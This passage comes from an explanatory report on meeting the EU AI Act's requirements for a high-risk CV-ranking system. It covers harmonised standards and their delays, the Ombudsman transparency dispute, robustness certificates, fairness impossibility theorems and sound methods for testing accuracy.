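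Using a standard is voluntary, and certificates for other standards do not have this legal effect. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is the most likely to cause confusion. The European Commission considered it as a basis for meeting Article 17 but rejected it because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. The standard treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, typically on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A system that ranks applicants and rejects suitable disabled ones might pose little risk to the firm's sales but a serious risk to those applicants.

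Under a second presumption, in Article 42(1), systems trained and tested on data reflecting the setting of intended use count as meeting Article 10(4), the paragraph on that setting. This saves the provider little work, because the fact it must prove is almost the same as the requirement. If the CV firm trains and tests its ranker on applications to Polish hospitals and sells it to Polish hospitals, it has a good claim to the presumption. It must still show that the data are sufficiently representative and that it has dealt with bias. A firm that builds on another company's language model may be unable to show even that the training data reflect the setting, because it seldom knows what all those data were.

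The third route, under Article 42(2), is a cybersecurity certificate or statement of conformity from an EU scheme whose reference has appeared in the Official Journal. The Commission adopted the first EU-wide scheme in January 2024. It builds on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of technology products such as smart cards. A certificate for the server's access controls would help show that outsiders can't edit the firm's hiring records, but the firm would have to test separately whether the ranker resists invisible text in a CV.

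The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of hardware and software, provides another route. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

- the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access;
- the manufacturer has proper processes for handling vulnerabilities, including security updates;
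- the declaration of conformity under that law demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Under the last condition, a firm cannot rely on ordinary software security alone and must still address data poisoning and adversarial inputs where they are relevant. Some providers cannot use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as downloadable software, and generally not services that customers use only through a browser. The CV firm would have to check which of these it sells. Even if it qualifies, it gains no presumption of compliance on accuracy, robustness or bias.

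### Where the standards stand

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Their members are the national standards bodies. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and revised its request in 2025. The request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

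The work fell behind early. The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and, as it told the Ombudsman, found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. The committee then missed both of its 2025 deadlines. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, with a target of late 2026. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, a draft may now skip the separate formal vote if national members approve it at the enquiry stage, when the public can also comment. The boards also decided to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to their working groups.

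The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. It mainly concerns Article 17, and its exact legal effect is not entirely clear. The Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15. But the Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 on the assumption that a standard could create a presumption for Article 17, and an authority would find it awkward to argue otherwise now that the Commission has cited EN 18286 for this purpose.

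The other standards are further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview from July, counts 35 JTC 21 documents under development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for enquiry in May. DIN, the German standards body, tracks other parts of this framework on a set of project pages, *AI trustworthiness framework*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

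| Subject | Document | Latest stage found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 2026 draft, German edition dated January 2027 | DIN |
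| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry ended 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

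The Luxembourg overview also lists drafts that had already reached enquiry under "development", so some of the last four may have reached that stage too.

In 2025 the committee planned to cover both accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2, according to an earlier DIN project page. The page for the current draft still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but DIN now describes the draft's content as transparency. Accuracy has moved to the new prEN 18229-4, which will contain terminology, requirements and guidance, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from StandICT.eu, an EU-backed project that supports standards experts. The description does not mention robustness, and none of the major European drafts on Luxembourg's list has robustness in its title. The committee may still put robustness into the accuracy standard or another document, but for now no draft can be clearly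 identified as covering the duty to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults.

EN 18286 went to enquiry in October 2025 and reached the Official Journal a year later. If other standards take about as long, the risk management standard would arrive around May 2027, and any draft that enters enquiry after early December 2026 would miss the date when the duties start to apply to the CV firm. Skipping the formal vote could save some months, but that time could be lost if a Commission review finds faults. The accuracy standard looks especially likely to be late because work on it began only in August 2026.

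The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it could also issue guidance to fill the gaps. The CV firm would be unwise to wait for common specifications or guidance. It can use published drafts as a guide to good practice, as long as it does not present them to customers or authorities as proof of conformity.

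### What a quality management system proves

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work. The October 2025 enquiry draft, partly available as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on management responsibility, staff competence, suppliers, changes to the system, complaints and incidents. Its clauses on verification and validation and on data management together fill at most two of about 55 pages. It has no normative references, so a firm can follow it without applying any other standard.

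Suppose the CV firm has a rule that the head of product must approve error rates for men and women before each release. The latest test shows that the ranker misses 30% of suitable men and 45% of suitable women, and the head of product approves these rates. An auditor who checks only whether the firm followed its rule will see a signed report and find nothing wrong. The draft defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so a stricter auditor could object to the release. But she would need a criterion for deciding that the gap breaches Article 10, and a quality management standard doesn't supply one.

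A manufacturer can hold a certified quality system for years while selling a defective product, as happened with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's quality system and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. In 2010 French authorities found that the company had been using cheap industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt* (2017) the Court of Justice held that the notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or check the company's business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. EU law has since introduced unannounced audits for medical devices. Most providers, unlike this manufacturer, are not committing fraud.

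CEN and CENELEC defend their approach in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). They say EN 18286 gives companies a concrete framework for controlling a system throughout its life and helps engineers apply the law in practice. They describe it as one of several building blocks. The consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts worked on the standard, also supports it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and so gives consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI.

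Article 17 requires a quality management system, but there are other good reasons for this approach. A test describes one version of a product on one set of data, while a CV ranker changes with each update and receives new kinds of CVs every month. The test therefore needs repeating, and only a continuing procedure can ensure that this happens. Procedures also make test results more believable, because the firm's records can show that it chose its accuracy metric before testing and reported every test it ran. A quality management system is therefore valuable support for test evidence, though it is a weak replacement for it.

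Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, tests should also be reproducible and able to demonstrate compliance objectively, and requirements should cover the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. A standard for Article 17 can hardly avoid regulating the company, but the standards for accuracy, cybersecurity and data can focus on the product, so an auditor should judge them by whether they specify how to test it.

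### Who writes the standards

Because a cited standard can shift the burden of proof, the people who write it considerably influence what the law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21 in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the committee and that the public can't see whom the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to ensure the publication of experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents, and to secure a better balance of interests, with rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

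The group relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which concerned faulty gravel under an Irish building, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which mostly concerned toy safety, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written six months before the complaint, described transparency as a key principle of the standards organisations. The Commission gave the Ombudsman a much fuller answer in February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process and review the results, and said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. It also noted that Parliament and Member States can object to a standard after publication. But it said it had no power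 to interfere in the technical content as long as a standard met the legal requirements. It argued that the judgment on disclosure does not cover drafts or minutes, because standards become part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites them. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

On this reasoning, the Commission must now disclose EN 18286 on request, but not the working papers that would show how the text came about. The legal argument is reasonable, but in practice it means that, outside the enquiry period, the public gets access to a standard only when it is too late to change it. The October 2025 measures made the enquiry period more important by allowing drafts to go straight from enquiry to publication.

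In a reply annexed to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC said that under their rules working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on them, but anyone may comment on a finished draft through a national member during the public enquiry. They also said they had gone further than usual for AI, with a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Their code of conduct still forbids participants to reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, when using information from the meetings that is not in the official minutes.

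The two sides also disagree about who sits on the committee. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's reply gives no response rate. The "independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients, which is what the complainant wanted to find out. The Commission acknowledged that it holds no official statistics on this and that the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. People outside the committee therefore cannot properly check either side's claim.

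Civil society groups do take an active part in writing the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this. It gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but these sums cover all their standards work, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a shortage of expertise. Few charities can assign staff to several drafts for years, as a large AI company can.

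The Commission's strongest argument is that JTC 21 needs the expertise of companies that build AI systems. The Commission's expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, and the same rule would remove these companies from JTC 21. A standard written without them might require tests that nobody can carry out. But the complainant mainly asked for disclosure, not for industry to be excluded, and an engineer from a large AI company can contribute just as much if the public knows who employs her.

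In a letter of April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for a meeting to discuss whether it had legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards organisations (Anjinho, 2026). On 25 November, she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed standards meaningfully before approving them and was working to involve civil society more (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get the bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so. The Ombudsman publicised this non-binding request two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

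## What can be proved mathematically about robustness and fairness

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a test report covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Such proofs now exist for some AI systems. The best-known proof in fairness research shows that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so a provider that promises to meet all of them usually cannot do so.

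### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Certified robustness is a proof that changing an input by up to a stated distance, called the radius, will not alter the output. Each input has its own radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that this proof, or certificate, shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the CV ranker rejects a suitable nurse, a certificate guarantees only that it would also reject slightly altered versions of her CV. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and provably stable.

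One way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, which works with any model, however large. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this existing idea. For an image, the method has four steps.

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
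2. Have the model classify each noisy copy.
3. Give the most common class as the answer.
4. Calculate the radius from the share of votes for the winner, p_A, and for the runner-up, p_B.

The formula for the radius is:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about −1.28 for 10%. If σ is 0.5 and the winner gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

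The proof relies on the fact that moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so the votes can't change too abruptly. Cohen and colleagues identified the model for which the winner's share would fall fastest, and showed that even then it falls only to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ turns a position back into a probability. That share reaches 50% when d is 0.64. They also proved that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

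Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a distance of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 163, or 100 values by 16 each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical test photograph, it is less than half a brightness step per value. People would hardly notice these changes. Moving the photograph a few pixels to the left doesn't change what it shows, but it usually produces a much larger distance, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

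The vote shares are estimates. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each large photograph and left up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Everyday use is faster, at 0.15 seconds per answer with 100 copies, but the system then gave no answer for 12% of images. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which takes the vote, so it does not cover the product if the provider sells the original model.

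*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy. These gains come partly from replacing the model with a simpler approximation near each input, so an auditor should ask whether the guarantee holds for the real model or only for the approximation.

### Why distance means little for a CV

Nobody can add a little noise to a word in a CV, because there is nothing halfway between "Python" and "Java". A developer could add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models turn text into, but a short distance between embeddings does not reliably mean a small difference in meaning. "Registered nurse" and "unregistered nurse" may lie close together, while two layouts of the same career may lie far apart. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) similarly objects that distance-based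 limits on language models depend on positions among the embeddings, when the task concerns the text itself.

Checking every possible text soon becomes impractical because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. Suppose an applicant hides one extra word in her CV, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The CV firm can check all 50,000 versions. If she hides three words, there are 125 trillion versions, and checking them at a million CVs per second would take about four years for one applicant.

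Researchers can partly get round this problem for short sentences. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a text benchmark called safeNLP. Its creators generated typos, word changes and paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their embeddings. They then asked competitors to prove that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. This defines a small change more sensibly than a fixed distance does. But the proof covers only a tiny classifier with 128 hidden units, not the language model that produces the embeddings, and a new paraphrase can land outside the box.

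The CV firm can still prove some useful things through the design of its software. If the software deletes the applicant's name before the CV reaches the model, changing the name can't change the score. The same is true of invisible text that the software removes. These proofs are trivial, but they cover every name and every hidden word, provided that the deletion always works. The firm would have to test that, since names also appear in email addresses and references.

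### Formal verification

Unlike smoothing, which builds a new classifier around a model, formal verification examines the trained network as it is. It looks for a proof of a stated property, or a counterexample. A common technique is to carry ranges through the network. Suppose an artificial neuron calculates 2x − y, where x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. Its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this for each neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible final score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the verifier has proved that the answer can't change. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again.

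According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition used a refined version of this technique. But Brau and colleagues explain that settling every such question for a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that with every known method, running times can rise very steeply as the network grows.

Verification works best when a system has few inputs and each has a clear meaning. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state a requirement over a range of situations and have a tool prove it. Other benchmarks test whether an output always rises when a certain input does. The CV firm could use this kind of test if the last stage of its ranker were a small network scoring, say, 20 facts from each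 CV. The firm could then prove that an extra year of relevant experience never lowers an applicant's score, but not that the software read the years correctly.

The largest network described in the competition report is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The report also includes two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but they have only two or three layers and their designers simplified them.

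Verifiers also have bugs. The tool that came fourth out of 13 gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a provider that relies on a verifier's result should name the tool and, ideally, confirm the result with another.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) summarise its three parts in *Lost in Vagueness*. Part 1 is an overview that divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops, formal methods give proofs, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Part 2 covers formal methods, and a planned Part 3 should cover attacks and distribution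 shift. When they wrote, the European standards bodies had adopted only Part 1. Adoption gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited Part 1 in the Official Journal for the AI Act.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness needs to specify what should stay stable and what changes the system should withstand. A certificate specifies both exactly, which makes it easy to audit, but it may cover the wrong changes. For example, a proof about tiny pixel changes is little help to a hospital whose new scanner produces darker images.

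### How large a certified model can be, and what it costs

Developers can also build stability into a network from the start by limiting its Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change. If the constant is 1, the scores move no farther than the input does. When the winning class leads the runner-up by 0.9 points, the certified radius is 0.9 divided by √2, again about 0.64. The calculation needs only one run of the model and has no risk of sampling error.

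In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to models with one and two billion parameters. Most earlier certified networks of this kind had fewer than a few hundred million. The table compares the two-billion-parameter model with results from the two other approaches. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 contains very small images in ten.

| Source and method | Images | Changes covered | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
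|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | Distance up to 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | Distance up to 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network | ImageNet | Distance up to 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network | ImageNet | Distance up to 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Ladner and colleagues, verification | CIFAR-10 | Every value by up to 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
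| Ladner and colleagues, verification | CIFAR-10 | Every value by up to 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Models without certificates have exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet for years, so certified models are much less accurate. At a distance of 1, the smoothed model from 2019 beats the much newer Lipschitz network on both measures. Hu and colleagues respond that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for some security uses, and that smoothing is so slow that most studies test no more than 1,000 images.

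Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because a method can fail to prove that a stable answer is stable. In the competition report, a wider version of the first CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network, so the wider network may well be just as robust. A provider should report undecided cases separately from proven failures.

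None of these results applies to the large language models that a CV ranker might use. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks. Attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate words to each other, has no Lipschitz constant in its standard form.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The argument that robustness reduces accuracy is that some of the clues a model learns are informative but easy to change. If suitable applicants in the training data often write "stakeholder management", a ranker that rewards the phrase will do better on ordinary CVs and worse on CVs from people who have copied it from a website. Making the ranker ignore the phrase improves robustness but reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added more noise, which gave larger radii but also hid details that the model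 needed. *LiST* (2026) points out that strict limits on Lipschitz networks restrict what they can learn to express.

One reply is that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, at least for small changes. People still recognise a cat after an invisible change to the photograph, so a perfect classifier would be both accurate and robust. On this view, the conflict comes from models that are too small, too little data, or overly cautious proofs. Results from Hu and colleagues offer some support. On 400 ImageNet categories, making their network four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, a larger network trained with additional artificial images also improved on both measures.

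Both arguments hold. Better models and more data can raise both figures over the years, but a developer with a given budget still has to choose between them. The two-billion-parameter model loses 16 points of ordinary accuracy when its developers train it for the larger radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) treats this trade-off as an advantage of Lipschitz networks, because the developer can set the balance explicitly.

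Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness, and the technical documentation must explain the trade-offs. Giving up some accuracy for a guarantee might be right for a camera that stops an industrial press when it detects a hand, if the errors mean needless stops. It would be a bad choice for the CV ranker, because the firm would reject suitable applicants more often to gain a guarantee about embeddings that corresponds to no realistic change in a CV.

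### Three measures of fairness

Researchers who want to prove something about fairness have to define it first. Three families of definition dominate the debate. For a system that shortlists applicants, they are:

- equal selection rates, where the system shortlists the same share of each group;
- equal error rates, where it wrongly shortlists the same share of unsuitable people in each group and misses the same share of suitable ones;
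- equal predictive value, where the same share of those it shortlists are suitable, whichever group they come from.

Precision is the share of shortlisted people who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable people who are shortlisted. Equal error rates therefore mean equal recall and equal false positive rates.

The conflict between these definitions emerged in a dispute about COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants,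 and when these rates differ, an imperfect prediction whose high-risk label means the same chance of reoffending for both groups must have different error rates for them.

The proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a group has N applicants and a share p of them is suitable, which is its base rate. The system correctly shortlists p × N × recall people. If precision is 80%, there is one unsuitable person on the shortlist for every four suitable ones, and in general there are (1 − precision)/precision for each. Dividing the number of unsuitable people on the shortlist by all (1 − p) × N unsuitable applicants gives:

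false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same in two groups, only the first factor can differ. It differs whenever the base rates do, so the false positive rates must then differ too, unless the system shortlists no unsuitable people or no suitable ones.

Suppose the CV ranker assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. 500 applicants are suitable in group A and 250 in group B, and the system has 80% precision and 80% recall in both. It shortlists 400 suitable and 100 unsuitable people from group A, so its false positive rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%. It shortlists 200 suitable and 50 unsuitable people from group B, so its false positive rate there is 50 out of 750, or 6.7%. The table shows what happens if the firm tries to make the results for the two groups more equal. Each cell gives group A first.

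| What the firm equalises | Shortlisted | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 500 / 250 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 6.7% |
| Both error rates | 500 / 350 | 80% / 57% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 167 / 250 | 80% / 80% | 27% / 80% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| Selection rate | 500 / 500 | 80% / at most 50% | 80% / at most 100% | 20% / at least 33% |

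Some of these repairs are absurd. The one in the second row equalises the error rates by inviting 100 more unsuitable people from group B, which helps no suitable applicant. The one in the third row rejects almost three-quarters of the suitable people in group A.

### The same result for scores

The conflict arises for a ranker's scores as well as for the yes-or-no decisions of a shortlist, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people in that group who score 0.7 are suitable. The average score of suitable people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unsuitable people.

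In both groups, suitable people have an average score of y and unsuitable people an average score of x. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of suitable people in it. In group A, half the people are suitable, so (x + y)/2 = 1/2, which gives x = 1 − y. In group B, a quarter are suitable, and the same calculation gives 3x = 1 − y. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the system predicts perfectly. If prediction is imperfect, the conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a firm can't avoid it by going back to human recruiters.

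Equal base rates make fairness possible but don't guarantee it. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, and so are probably selected less often. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 250 are suitable. In the first group, a ranker gives 250 people a score of 0.7 and the rest 0.1. The ranker can't interpret the second group's foreign qualifications, so it gives everyone in that group 0.25. Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated, but an employer that invites everyone who scores above 0.5 will invite nobody from the second group.

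### Choosing a criterion under the Act

The AI Act doesn't specify a measure of fairness, and a regulator can't reasonably demand that every measure be equal across groups. The CV firm therefore has to choose one and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

The reasons depend on who is harmed by which error. A false positive may send a defendant to prison, but in hiring it gets someone an interview, and the serious harm falls on suitable people whom the system misses. Recall is therefore a good main criterion for a CV ranker. The firm should also report selection rates, because courts often begin with them when assessing indirect discrimination, and an employer may have to justify the gap between 50% and 25% in the example. Precision matters mainly to the employer, though much lower precision for one group could lead recruiters to distrust everyone in it.

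Chouldechova notes that a developer can equalise error rates by using a different cut-off score for each group. For an EU employer, this carries the legal risk discussed earlier, because it treats applicants differently based on a protected characteristic.

Some researchers and practitioners think the impossibility result matters less than it seems, because it rules out exact equality, which the law does not require. If the base rates in the example were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 20% and 16.4%, a difference that few people would call unfair. A better model also narrows the gap. With 90% precision and recall, the original false positive rates of 20% and 6.7% fall to 10% and 3.3%. Chouldechova found for COMPAS that letting precision differ by a few percentage points between groups allowed many more combinations of error rates. A provider that cites the theorem to excuse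 a large gap should therefore have to show how much of it the difference in base rates explains.

A more serious objection is that the base rates may be biased. Chouldechova raises this about her own data, because police records show who was caught. In the national statistics she cites, the police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The CV firm's figures come from past recruiters. Suppose 400 people in group B were suitable, but recruiters marked 150 of them as unsuitable. If 30 of those 150 are among the 50 apparent false positives, the system has found 230 of the 400 suitable people. Its true recall for group B is 57.5%, although the test report gives 80% and shows the two groups as equal.

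The theorem still holds in that case, but it describes the recruiters' labels and not the applicants. The firm's definition of suitability can also distort the base rates. If it counts only people with unbroken careers as suitable, it lowers the base rate for women. Before relying on a difference in base rates, the firm should have to justify its definition and produce evidence, from a source other than the same recruiters, that the difference is real.

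## Tests of accuracy and robustness

Mathematical proofs cover very little of what a CV ranker does, so most of the firm's evidence on accuracy and robustness will have to come from tests. Article 15(3) requires the firm to declare a level of accuracy in its instructions for use. The firm can raise or lower this figure by several points without changing the product, by choosing a different metric or different test data.

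### Choosing a metric

In its request for harmonised standards, the European Commission also used accuracy in the broad sense of a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) use a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate to show why the share of correct answers is not enough. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

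Suppose the CV firm tests two versions of its ranker on the same 1,000 applications, 200 of them from suitable applicants. Version B uses a lower cut-off score than version A, so it shortlists more applicants.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people missed | 40 | 20 |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 40 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| Precision | 80% | 64% |

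Version A is more accurate only because accuracy gives equal weight to missing a suitable applicant and wasting an interview. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to multiply one type of error by a factor for its relative importance. Version B is better if missing a suitable applicant is more than three times as bad as wasting an interview. Choosing that factor is a moral judgement, and in medicine some people reject weighing a patient's death against a hospital's efficiency at all.

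Popular summary metrics involve similar judgements, but these are harder to see. The F-score combines precision and recall, using a setting for their relative importance. Because the setting's effect is not proportional, an auditor can't easily work out how much the developer valued each. AUROC is the probability that a system scores a random suitable person above a random unsuitable one. It doesn't measure how the system performs at the cut-off an employer will use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the separate metrics.

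International standards describe possible metrics but leave the choice to developers. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that ISO/IEC TS 4213 gives an overview of metrics for classification. Under ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on software testing, developers should justify their choice based on the risks. The CV firm could reasonably declare recall and precision at its recommended cut-off. If it also declares 92% accuracy, it should add that rejecting everyone would be 80% accurate.

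### Keeping the test data separate

Splitting old applications at random into training and test data is often not good enough. If one woman applied for six vacancies, some of her applications may land in the training data and others in the test data, and the ranker will look better on new applicants than it is. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same problem with several photographs of one patient. Their solution is to split the data by patient, although this makes it harder to balance the two sets in other respects.

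Developers usually achieve that balance through stratified sampling, which gives each set the same proportions of, for example, women and men. To balance several characteristics at once, they need either a very large dataset or a compromise. With a compromise, a test set may have the right shares of women and of black applicants but too few black women to test how well the system performs for them.

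The firm can also spoil a good test set by using it too often. If 20 versions of the ranker all had a true accuracy of 92% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 93.6% on 1,000 applications by luck alone. The errors of similar versions overlap, so the real effect would be smaller, but it always inflates the measured accuracy. The firm should choose a version using its validation data and run the final test once.

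### The margin of error

Even a clean test gives only an estimate, because another 1,000 applications would have produced a slightly different result. For a measured share p on n cases, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.92 and n = 1,000, the margin is about 1.7 percentage points, so the true accuracy plausibly lies between 90.3% and 93.7%. For a subgroup of 50 people with the same measured accuracy, the margin is about 7.5 points. The formula is rough for groups this small, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives 81% to 97%.

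Recall is even less certain because it is calculated only from the suitable applicants. If ten of the 50 are suitable and the ranker finds eight, its recall for the group is 80%, with a range of 49% to 94%. To reduce the margin to two points, the firm would need about 1,540 suitable applicants from the group, or about 7,700 applicants in total if one in five is suitable. Few companies will have that many applicants from every group, and those that don't should publish the range with the figure.

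When there is no simple formula for a metric's confidence interval, developers use bootstrapping. They draw 1,000 cases at random from the 1,000 test cases, putting each one back after drawing it, and recalculate the metric. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. If some people applied more than once, developers should draw people instead of applications.

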